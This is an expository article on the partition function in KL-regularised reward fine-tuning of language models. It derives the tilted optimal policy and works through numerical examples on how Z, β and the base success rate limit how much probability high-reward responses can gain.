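# The partition function in KL-regularised fine-tuning, and how it limits the probability of high-reward responses

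## What is the partition function in reward fine-tuning?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers train it on a large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. Many then adjust it with a reward, a number that scores each response. The score may come from a reward model (a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer) or from a program that checks whether a solution is correct. Training on predicted preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Both usually aim to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the model as it was before reward training.

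This objective has an exact solution. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This constant is called the partition function, a term from physics, and is written Z. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, and a high reward for any of them makes it larger, so even a response with the highest reward can end up unlikely.

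### The objective

Fix one prompt. The symbols are these:

- y is a complete response, from its first token (a word or piece of a word) to its last.
- π_ref is the reference policy, the model before fine-tuning for reward, and π_ref(y) is the probability it gives to y.
- π is the policy in training, and π(y) is the probability it gives to y.
- r(y) is the reward of y.
- β, a positive number, is the temperature. It sets the weight of the penalty.

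The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it here, take the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) for each response and average the results under π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

The penalty can also be written separately for each response, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows. Each response y receives its reward minus β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With natural logarithms, a response that is ten times as likely under π as under π_ref loses about 2.3β of its reward.

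Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, if there is only one. A better reward model would not prevent this, because it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Some recent training recipes leave the penalty out. β is then zero, so the exponential formula no longer applies and there is no Z.

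### Deriving the optimum

Write both parts of the objective as one sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The reward r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence with its sign flipped. The one obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z:

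Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing each term by Z produces a proper distribution, the tilted distribution (or Gibbs distribution):

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace the denominator in the second line with Z·π*(y). The logarithm of Z comes out of the sum, because the probabilities π(y) add up to one, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Dymetman (2026) proves this identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and derives the solution from it. The first term does not depend on π. The second term lowers the total unless π equals π*, when it is zero. So π* is the unique best policy, and the highest achievable value of the objective is β log Z, the soft value.

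The identity also applies to networks that cannot represent π* exactly. Within any restricted set of policies, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), so training with this objective means getting as close as possible to the fixed target π*. Fan (2026) cautions in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that many working algorithms optimise approximations of the objective, while the formula describes the optimum of the exact objective.

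Fan reaches the same π* by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. That route is longer, but it makes the role of Z easier to see. At the optimum,

r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = β log Z

for every response y. Reward minus penalty comes out equal across the board. If some response were still worth more than the others after its penalty, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective, and its penalty would grow with each such move until the advantage was gone. Rearranging gives the amplification factor, the number of times likelier a response becomes:

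π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z = exp((r(y) − β log Z)/β)

Fine-tuning raises a response's probability exactly when its reward exceeds the soft value, β log Z. A response with a good reward still loses probability if β log Z is higher.

Z must be finite, which is always true when the set of responses is finite or the rewards have an upper bound, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Fine-tuning multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under that policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models typically give every token sequence some probability, so in practice the problem is tiny probabilities rather than zeros.

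### One calculation

Suppose a single response has reference probability 0.01 and reward 1, every other response has reward 0, and β = 0.25. The exponential for the good response is exp(1/0.25) = exp(4) ≈ 54.6, and for the others it is exp(0) = 1. Then

Z = 0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.546 + 0.990 = 1.536

and the good response ends with probability 0.546/1.536 ≈ 0.36. Its amplification factor is about 35.5 rather than 54.6, because its own enlarged weight is part of the sum that divides it. Each of the other responses shrinks to about 65% of its former probability.

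At the optimum, the one response that earns any reward has a probability of only 0.36. The table compares this optimum with some alternatives, all of which keep the other responses in their original proportions.

| Probability of the good response | Expected reward | KL from the reference policy | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no fine-tuning) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.355 (tilted distribution) | 0.355 | 0.993 | 0.107 |
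| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.614 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 4.605 | −0.151 |

The value 0.107 equals β log Z, as it should. A model that always gave the good response would score worse than one with no fine-tuning, because its expected reward would be 0.99 higher but its penalty would be 1.15. So a trained model that gives this response only 36% of the time has not necessarily failed to learn, because 36% is the optimal probability at this β.

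The tilted distribution also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy of all policies with the same expected reward, which here is 0.355. Dymetman derives this general fact from the same kind of identity.

### What Z depends on

Z depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β. If the reference policy in the example had earned reward 1 on half of its attempts instead of one in a hundred, Z would be about 27.8 instead of 1.536. The reference probabilities and the rewards both change with the prompt, so a full training run, which averages the objective over many prompts, involves a separate partition function for each one.

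Z and π* do not depend on the policy being trained, so they stay the same while each update changes that policy's probabilities. They change only if a developer changes something they are computed from, for example by switching to a newer reference policy partway through training or by retraining the reward model.

Taken literally, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and that is the usual reason for calling it intractable. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observe that the texts themselves drop out. Responses with equal rewards contribute equal exponentials, so one can group them and keep only the total reference probability at each reward level. What remains is an average over rewards:

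Z = E[exp(r/β)], with r the reward of a response drawn from π_ref

Statisticians call this expression a moment generating function. For a random quantity R, the function maps a number t to the average of exp(tR), and its derivatives at t = 0 give the mean of R, the mean of R², and so on. Z is the value of this function at t = 1/β when R is the reward of a response sampled from the reference policy. In the example, the function is 0.99 + 0.01·exp(t), which again gives 1.536 at t = 4. Z would be the same if the 1% were spread over a thousand correct responses instead of one. Each would become 35.5 times more likely, and their total probability would still be 36%.

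The slope of log Z with respect to the inverse temperature λ = 1/β is the expected reward of the tilted distribution at that λ. In the example, this is 0.01·exp(4)/1.536, or 0.355.

If we draw 1,000 responses from the example's reference policy, about 10 will be the good response, with a weight of 54.6 each, and 990 will be others, with a weight of 1 each. The average weight is then 1.536, which is Z. If we then pick one of the 1,000 at random in proportion to weight, we get the good response 546 times in 1,536, or 36% of the time. This procedure is called soft best-of-N sampling. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that for bounded rewards, the distribution of its output approaches π* as the number of draws grows. But the number of draws needed can be very large when rare high rewards dominate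 the average.

### Where the formula comes from

This mathematics predates language models. In statistical physics, the probability that a system at a fixed temperature is in a given state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), and the partition function is the sum that normalises these probabilities. Reward corresponds to negative energy, and β log Z to minus the free energy. The derivation relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, an inequality that goes back to J. Willard Gibbs in the nineteenth century and became a basic tool of information theory. Actuaries have used the same reweighting since F. Esscher introduced it in 1932, and statisticians call it exponential tilting.

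Control theorists developed the version with a reward and a KL penalty in the 2000s. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered a system that moves at random between states and a controller that can change the probability of each move, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. The optimal probability of moving to a state is the uncontrolled probability times the exponential of minus the future cost from that state, divided by a normalising sum. That sum depends on the current state but not on the next one, just as Z depends on the prompt but not on the response. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, treated continuous motion with random noise and showed that the lowest achievable expected cost is a free energy, with the noise in the role of temperature. His partition sum is over whole trajectories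 rather than states at one moment, which is closer to the language-model case because a response is a sequence of token choices. Kappen traces the logarithmic substitution behind the result to Schrödinger.

Dymetman thinks language model researchers then largely rediscovered these results independently. Jiao and colleagues credit Ziegler and colleagues (2019), early users of human preferences for fine-tuning, with recognising that reward training exponentially tilts the reference policy.

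In 2022 Korbak and colleagues gave the formula a Bayesian reading. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a divergence from it. In the example, prior odds of 1 to 99 times evidence of 54.6 give posterior odds of about 0.55 to 1, the same 36% as before. A response with a tiny reference probability needs a large r/β to become likely, just as a hypothesis with a tiny prior needs strong evidence to become credible. But the "evidence" is not the probability of any observation, so Fan uses the terms pseudo-likelihood and generalised Bayes update. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

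### Two temperatures, and a warning about symbols

β is not the temperature setting that users of language models meet. That one, the sampling temperature, acts when a finished model writes: the software raises each next-token probability to the power of one over the setting and rescales. No reward is involved. A low sampling temperature favours whatever the model already finds likely at each step, right or wrong. A low β changes the optimum of training, and it does so in favour of responses with high rewards. A user can change the sampling temperature with every request, whereas the developer chooses β before training.

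The meaning of β also varies between papers. Work on fine-tuning mostly uses β for the weight on the KL penalty, as above. Physicists usually use it for the inverse temperature, and Kappen uses λ for the temperature and β for its inverse, so both letters have swapped meanings. With a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the exponential is exp(10), about 22,000. Someone who reads 0.1 as the inverse temperature will compute exp(0.1), about 1.1, and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning barely changes the model.

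## How much probability can the best responses receive?

Fine-tuning multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator can be very large. For example, with a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, it is exp(20), or about 485 million. If good responses are common under the reference policy, their large numerators also make Z large, which cancels most of the increase. If they are very rare, Z stays close to 1 and the multiplier is close to exp(r/β), but their initial probability may be so low that they remain unlikely after fine-tuning.

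### The gain threshold and the bound on amplification

As the derivation of the optimum showed, a response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds the soft value, β log Z:

β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

The soft value cannot exceed the highest reward, r_max, because Z is an average of exponentials and none of them is larger than exp(r_max/β). It also cannot fall below r̄, the average reward of responses drawn from the reference policy. The reason is Jensen's inequality: for a function that curves upwards, such as the exponential, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. If half the responses have reward 0 and half have reward 1, and β = 1, the average of exp(0) and exp(1) is 1.86, while exp(0.5) is only 1.65. In general,

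Z = E[exp(r/β)] ≥ exp(r̄/β), so β log Z ≥ r̄

Putting this into the amplification factor gives an upper limit for every response:

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp((r(y) − r̄)/β) ≤ exp((r_max − r̄)/β)

The gap between the best reward and the reference policy's average reward limits how much fine-tuning can amplify a response's probability. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference policy averages 0.9, no response can become more than exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely. If it averages 0.1, the limit is exp(9), about 8,100. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a bound that needs only the range of rewards. If rewards lie between −B and B, amplification lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). For a range of width 1 and β = 0.1, the upper bound is exp(10), about 22,000, however good the reference policy is. Jensen's inequality gives the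 tighter limit because it uses the average reward.

The exact size of the slack is also known. Averaging the first equation of this section over responses from the reference policy turns its left side into −β·KL(π_ref‖π*), and rearranging gives

β log Z = r̄ + β·KL(π_ref‖π*)

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives this result for training in which the reference policy generated the data. The true amplification factor is the Jensen limit multiplied by exp(−KL(π_ref‖π*)). This divergence is an average under π_ref, whereas the one in the training penalty is an average under π*. In the earlier example, with one good response of probability 0.01 and β = 0.25, the limit is 52.5 and the divergence is 0.389, so the true factor is 35.5, as before. The limit is close to the true factor when tilting moves little probability, and far above it when tilting moves most of the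 probability. With a good response of probability one in a million and β = 0.05, the limit is 485 million, but the response becomes only about a million times likelier because its probability cannot exceed 1.

If rewards vary at all, the soft value is strictly above r̄, so a response with exactly the average reward always loses probability. When rewards take many values, a response somewhat better than average can lose probability too.

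A response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that such responses rarely occur because the softmax that produces next-token probabilities never outputs zero, so only generation rules that forbid a token can exclude a response. Many correct responses are still so improbable that nobody will see them in any realistic number of attempts, and for these the size of the multiplier matters.

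### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a program checks the answers, the reward is often simply 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Write A₁ for the base success rate, the probability that the reference policy answers correctly. Z then has just two parts:

Z = (1 − A₁) + A₁·exp(1/β)

The term 1 − A₁ comes from the incorrect responses and the term A₁·exp(1/β) from the correct ones. The success rate of the tilted distribution is the correct responses' share of Z:

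π*(correct) = A₁·exp(1/β) / Z

Z lies between 1 and exp(1/β), so the soft value lies between 0 and 1. At any β, fine-tuning raises the probability of every correct response and lowers the probability of every incorrect one. All correct responses have the same amplification factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change.

The probability of an incorrect response is (1 − A₁)/Z. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

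π*(correct)/π*(incorrect) = exp(1/β) · A₁/(1 − A₁)

The ratio on the left is the odds of success. Tilting multiplies any starting odds by exp(1/β). For example, with A₁ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 22,026 to 9,999, a success rate of 69%.

The table gives the success rate of the tilted distribution for three base success rates. The last column gives the β at which success reaches 50%.

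| Base success rate A₁ | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.36 | 0.996 | 0.9999998 | 0.218 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0054 | 0.69 | 0.99998 | 0.109 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00005 | 0.022 | 0.998 | 0.072 |

In the middle column, where β = 0.1, the multiplier exp(1/β) is about 22,000 in all three rows, but the optimal policy's success rate also depends on how often the reference policy succeeds. The optimal policy almost always solves a prompt that the reference policy solves once in a hundred attempts, but it fails 98% of the time on one that the reference policy solves once in a million.

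### Two regimes

The table makes sense once we ask which responses supply most of Z.

Z is close to 1 as long as incorrect responses contribute most of it. The probability of each correct response is then multiplied by almost exp(1/β), so the success rate is roughly A₁·exp(1/β). It grows nearly in proportion to A₁ and exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.1, raising A₁ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ raises the success rate from 2.2% to 18%.

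Once correct responses supply most of Z, Z is roughly A₁·exp(1/β). The exponentials in the numerator and denominator of the success rate then cancel, and the rate saturates just below 1. In this regime, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *GIST* that the amplification factor is about 1/A₁ for a correct response and about exp(−1/β)/A₁ for an incorrect one. Lowering β further barely raises the probability of correct responses, though it keeps reducing the remaining probability of errors. Raising A₁ also has little effect on the success rate. At β = 0.1, increasing A₁ from 0.01 to 0.1 raises it only from 99.6% to 99.96%.

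A single expression covers both regimes. Dividing the top and bottom of exp(1/β)/Z by exp(1/β) gives

amplification of a correct response = 1 / (A₁ + (1 − A₁)·exp(−1/β))

Fine-tuning multiplies the probability of the best responses by at most the smaller of exp(1/β) and 1/A₁, where A₁ is their probability under the reference model. The actual factor is at least half of this bound, so the bound is a quick estimate. If A₁ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000 and 1/A₁ is 1,000,000, so β sets the limit. If β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million, so the limit is 1/A₁, because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

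The regimes meet where the two parts of Z are equal, A₁·exp(1/β) = 1 − A₁, or

β = 1/log((1 − A₁)/A₁)

At this β the success rate is exactly one half. The formula applies when A₁ is below one half. Because of the logarithm, making correct responses a hundred times rarer, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, lowers the halfway point only from 0.109 to 0.072. The change from failure to success becomes more abrupt as correct responses become rarer. Going from 10% to 90% success always takes an increase of log 81 ≈ 4.4 in 1/β. This requires lowering β from 0.42 to 0.15 for A₁ = 0.01, but only from 0.086 to 0.062, a little more than a quarter, for A₁ = 10⁻⁶.

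This sensitivity makes it hard to predict the outcome for difficult prompts, because nobody can measure a very small A₁ directly. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails on all 8,192 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 0.00037 at 95% confidence. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution would succeed 89% of the time if the true rate were 0.00037, but 2% of the time if it were one in a million. A run of 8,192 failures does not rule out either rate, since it happens about 5% of the time at the higher rate and about 99% of the time at the lower one.

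### Tilting more than once

The odds rule also gives the effect of replacing the reference policy during training. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and −13.8 at one in a million. Tilting adds 1/β to the log-odds.

If a developer tilts the reference policy, makes the result the new reference and tilts again, the increases in the log-odds of a correct response add up. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives this for idealised training that uses the previous step's policy as the reference at every step. Each step adds w/β to the log-odds, where w is the difference between the effective rewards for correct and incorrect responses. This difference may depend on the current success rate.

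With A₁ = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.25 and a constant w of 1, one tilt adds 4 to the log-odds and raises the success rate to 0.00005, as in the table. The rate is 0.003 after two tilts, 0.14 after three and 0.90 after four. Four rounds have the same effect as a single tilt of the original policy at β = 0.0625. Each round's penalty covers only the drift since the reference policy was last replaced, so several rounds can move the policy much further from the original than one round at the same β. The limits in this section therefore apply to one fixed reference policy at a time.

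The result is different if training proceeds in rounds but keeps the original reference policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In this version, the effective reward depends on the success rate of the previous round's policy, while the penalty still refers to the original reference policy. The success rate converges to a value that depends on A₁ and β and is always higher than A₁.

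### Where in a response the gain comes from

A language model does not choose whole responses at once. It picks one token after another, so the amplification of a response has to come from changes at individual tokens. Huang and colleagues write this out. For an unfinished response s, let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish it. The tilted probability of the next token a is then

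π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · Z(sa)/Z(s)

where sa is the unfinished response with a added. The threshold is the same as before, applied locally: a token gains probability exactly when it raises the soft value.

In the earlier example with A₁ = 0.01 and β = 0.25, Z is 1.536 before the first token. Suppose the reference policy begins 10% of its responses with a certain token, and 5% of those responses are correct. After this token, Z is 0.95 + 0.05 × 54.6 = 3.68. The token becomes 3.68/1.536 ≈ 2.4 times more likely, so it now begins 24% of responses. A correct response that starts with this token still becomes 35.5 times more likely overall, because the combined probability of its later tokens rises by the remaining factor of 14.8.

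Fine-tuning can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/π_ref(a|s), since the new probability cannot exceed 1. A token with a reference probability of 0.9 can become at most 11% more likely. When a correct response becomes thousands of times more likely, most of the gain must therefore come at points where the reference policy rarely takes the right step. However, Huang and colleagues note that a token may be improbable without improving the chance of success.

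### The KL cost of a success rate

β determines the success rate by setting a price on divergence, so it helps to know how much divergence each success rate requires. Call the target success rate μ. A tilted distribution with this success rate multiplies every correct response's probability by μ/A₁ and every incorrect response's by (1 − μ)/(1 − A₁). Averaging the logarithms of these factors gives its KL divergence from the reference policy:

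κ(μ) = μ log(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A₁))

This is also the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability μ and one that lands heads with probability A₁. It does not depend on the number of possible responses or their lengths.

The tilted distribution is the cheapest way to reach a given expected reward, so no policy can reach the same success rate for less. With right-or-wrong rewards, this becomes visible if we split the divergence of any policy π with success rate μ into three parts:

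KL(π‖π_ref) = κ(μ) + μ·KL_correct + (1 − μ)·KL_incorrect

KL_correct measures how far π has changed the relative probabilities among correct responses, and KL_incorrect measures the same among incorrect ones. Neither can be negative, and both are zero for the tilted distribution. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split to analyse why one training method forgets earlier skills more than another. A method can increase its divergence by changing relative probabilities within either group, which does not raise the success rate.

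*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the lower bound differently, from the data processing inequality. Replacing each response with a label, correct or incorrect, discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the two label distributions is κ(μ), so the divergence between the full distributions is at least κ(μ). The bound applies to any procedure that raises the success rate, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. For example, if a developer draws 100 responses from a reference policy with A₁ = 0.01 and keeps a correct one if there is one, the success rate is 63%. A model trained to match that rate must have a KL divergence of at least 2.27 from the reference policy.

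The table lists the minimum cost for several success rates.

| Target success rate | A₁ = 10⁻² | A₁ = 10⁻⁴ | A₁ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 7.96 | 12.11 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 9.06 | 13.62 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 9.21 | 13.82 |

The required divergence is at most −log A₁, the value in the last row. This is the divergence of the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on the response being correct, because filtering multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1/A₁. Dymetman proves that every other policy that always succeeds has a higher divergence. Even if the reference policy gives a correct response one time in a million, perfect success requires a divergence of only 13.8.

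But the tilted distribution never quite reaches 100% success, because the slope of κ grows without limit as μ approaches 1, even though κ itself stays below its ceiling. The slope at μ is the log-odds of μ minus the log-odds of A₁. Increasing μ is worthwhile only while the added reward exceeds β times the added divergence, so the best μ is the point where β times the slope equals 1. This is the odds rule again. For A₁ = 10⁻⁶, going from 99% to 100% success adds 0.01 to the expected reward and about 0.19 to the divergence. This is better than staying at 99% only if β is below about 0.05, and even then it is better to stop slightly short of 100%.

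The ceiling also explains where the halfway point lies. The penalty for perfect success is β·log(1/A₁), and the maximum reward is 1. These are equal at β = 1/log(1/A₁), which for small A₁ is almost exactly the β that gives 50% success. For A₁ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the filtered model has a penalty of 1.38 and a reward of 1, so its objective is negative and the untrained model scores better. At β = 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.69 and the objective rises to 0.31, so near-perfect success becomes worthwhile.

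### Choosing a success rate instead of β

Dymetman argues from these formulas that developers should specify μ instead of β. The value of β does not by itself reveal how the resulting model will behave. A success rate of 90% has the same meaning for every model. To find the β that produces it, solve the odds rule for β:

β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A₁)/A₁))

Dymetman calculates the β needed to give the best responses 90% probability. A weak reference policy with A₁ = 0.1 needs β ≈ 0.23, a moderate one with A₁ = 0.5 needs β ≈ 0.45, and a strong one with A₁ = 0.9 needs an infinite β because it already meets the target and should not change. An experiment that uses the same β for all three therefore confounds how high the target is with how good the model was at the start.

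The same confusion arises within a single training run, because A₁ differs between prompts. With β = 0.23 for every prompt, the optimal success rate is about 90% where A₁ = 0.1, 99% where A₁ = 0.5, and below 1% where A₁ = 0.0001. Reaching 90% on the hardest of these prompts would require β ≈ 0.088.

A drawback of specifying μ is that it requires an estimate of A₁, whereas β goes directly into the training objective. Dymetman acknowledges this and suggests estimating A₁ by sampling some responses from the reference policy and checking them, then computing β from the result. Moderate errors in the estimate do limited harm. If the true A₁ is half the estimate, the odds of success are roughly half what the developer intended, so a target of 90% becomes about 82%. If the true A₁ is a tenth of the estimate, the same target becomes about 47%. When no sample succeeds on a prompt, there is no usable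 estimate, and the choice of β matters most for these prompts.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, also compute a separate β for each prompt from an estimated base success rate, but they do not fix a target success rate. They start from a different goal: maximise the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, minus the usual KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the optimum is still a tilted distribution, with β replaced by

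β_eff = β / (k·(1 − p*)^(k−1))

where p* is the optimal probability of success on a single attempt. Since β_eff depends on p* and p* depends on β_eff, they combine this formula with the odds rule into one equation:

k·(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β·[log(p*/(1 − p*)) − log(A₁/(1 − A₁))]

As p* rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, which a computer can find quickly. When k = 1, the left side is 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary odds rule.

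Solving it for k = 4 and β = 0.1 shows how much the optimal success rate depends on the goal. For a prompt with A₁ = 0.5, the optimal success rate on one attempt falls from 99.995% to 72%. At 72%, four attempts almost always include a success, so further improvement would add less reward than KL penalty. For a prompt with A₁ = 10⁻⁶, the rate rises from 2% to 31% because β_eff is 0.077 instead of 0.1. This small reduction has a large effect because 0.077 is close to the halfway point for this prompt.

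## What changes when rewards take many values?

When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, every wrong answer has reward 0 and adds little to Z. Reward models give graded scores, as do programs that count how many tests a piece of code passes. With graded scores, a response nearly as good as the best one also has a large exponentiated reward. If such responses are common, they can make up most of Z and leave little probability for the best one.

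### Good responses against excellent ones

Sort the possible responses to a prompt into three groups. Under the reference policy, ordinary responses have a total probability of 0.899 and reward 0, good ones have 0.1 and reward 0.7, and excellent ones have 0.001 and reward 1. At β = 0.1,

Z = 0.899 × 1 + 0.1 × exp(7) + 0.001 × exp(10) ≈ 0.9 + 109.7 + 22.0 = 132.6

Each group's share of the tilted distribution is its term divided by Z. The good group gets 83% and the ordinary group less than 1%. Each excellent response becomes 166 times more likely, but the excellent group gets only 17% because it started at 0.1%.

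If the good group's reward were 0 instead of 0.7, Z would be 23.0 and the excellent group would get 96% of the probability, even though the excellent responses are unchanged. The table shows the results for rewards between these two values.

| Reward of the good group | Z | Excellent share | Good share | Average reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 96% | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.31 |
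| 0.3 | 24.9 | 88% | 8% | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 37.8 | 58% | 39% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 132.6 | 17% | 83% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 833.2 | 3% | 97% | 0.90 | 0.67 |

As the reward for a tenth of the responses increases, the optimal policy's average reward (fifth column) falls from 0.96 to 0.75 before it recovers. The policy that gives excellent responses 96% of the time is still available, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is 6.4, so the penalty at this β is 0.64, which leaves 0.32. Once good responses have a reward of 0.7, a policy with a divergence of only 2.6 has an average reward of 0.75, or 0.49 after the penalty. The soft value, which subtracts the penalty, rises all the way down the table.

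It helps to put the probability of a group inside the exponential. A group with probability p and reward r contributes

p·exp(r/β) = exp((r − β·log(1/p))/β)

so groups compete on reward minus a charge for rarity, β·log(1/p). At β = 0.1, each factor of ten in rarity costs 0.23. The excellent group comes out at 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 and the good group at 0.7 − 0.23 = 0.47. Excellent responses are a hundred times rarer than good ones, so they would need a lead of 0.46 in reward to draw level, and they have a lead of 0.3.

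### Rewards that follow a bell curve

A reward model's scores vary continuously, so the sum over groups becomes an integral. The easiest case is a Gaussian, in which the rewards of responses from the reference policy have mean μ, standard deviation σ and a density proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²). Tilting multiplies this density by exp(r/β), which adds r/β to the exponent. Completing the square gives

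−(r − μ)²/2σ² + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/2σ² + μ/β + σ²/2β²

The first term on the right is a bell curve of the same width, centred σ²/β higher. The other two do not depend on r, so they are log Z:

Z = exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²)

A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the soft value, μ + σ²/2β, which is exactly halfway between the mean rewards before and after fine-tuning.

Tilting does not narrow the spread. With right-or-wrong rewards, a small β makes nearly every response equally good, whereas here the whole distribution slides upwards and the tilted policy's rewards vary as much as before. The probability of a reward above some threshold t is

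P(r > t) = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ − σ/β)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Only the ratio σ/β matters, which is the shift measured in standard deviations.

| Threshold above the old mean | Reference policy | σ/β = 1 | σ/β = 2 | σ/β = 3 | σ/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
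| KL from the reference policy | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |

For half of the responses to exceed the 3σ threshold, the KL divergence must be 4.5. A right-or-wrong reward that gives 1 for exceeding the same threshold would require only 2.6, by the formula for the KL divergence needed to reach a given success rate. The graded reward requires more because it also moves probability towards higher-scoring responses among those on each side of the threshold.

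Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain in average reward that holds for any reward distribution. It follows from two expressions for the soft value. The average reward of π* is β log Z + β·KL(π*‖π_ref), and the average reward of π_ref is β log Z − β·KL(π_ref‖π*). Subtracting one from the other removes Z:

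gain = β·[KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)]

In the Gaussian case both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ²/β, which equals σ·√(2·KL). Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Earlier researchers observed this square-root pattern in experiments, but it is exact only in special cases such as this one.

Real reward scores are close to Gaussian, but often need a mixture of two Gaussians rather than one. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) had the language model Tülu 3 8B write 1,024 responses to each of nine randomly chosen school mathematics problems, and plotted the scores from a reward model. For each problem, the scores formed two overlapping humps that a mixture of two Gaussians fitted well, and the same pattern appeared with all three reward models they used. They suspect that the two humps come from training reward models on pairs of preferred and rejected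 answers, which pushes scores into two clusters.

Tilting a mixture combines both effects described so far. Each hump's mean rises by σ²/β, and its weight is multiplied by its own partition function, exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²). The variance term grows faster than the mean term as β falls, so a wide hump eventually outweighs a narrow one with a higher mean. Suppose 90% of responses come from a hump with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 10% from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 0.2, the second hump receives 90% of the probability despite its lower mean.

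### When there are only so many responses

The average reward over a finite set of responses cannot exceed the best reward in the set. In the Gaussian formula, the average rises without limit as β falls, so the formula must be wrong for a finite set once β is small enough.

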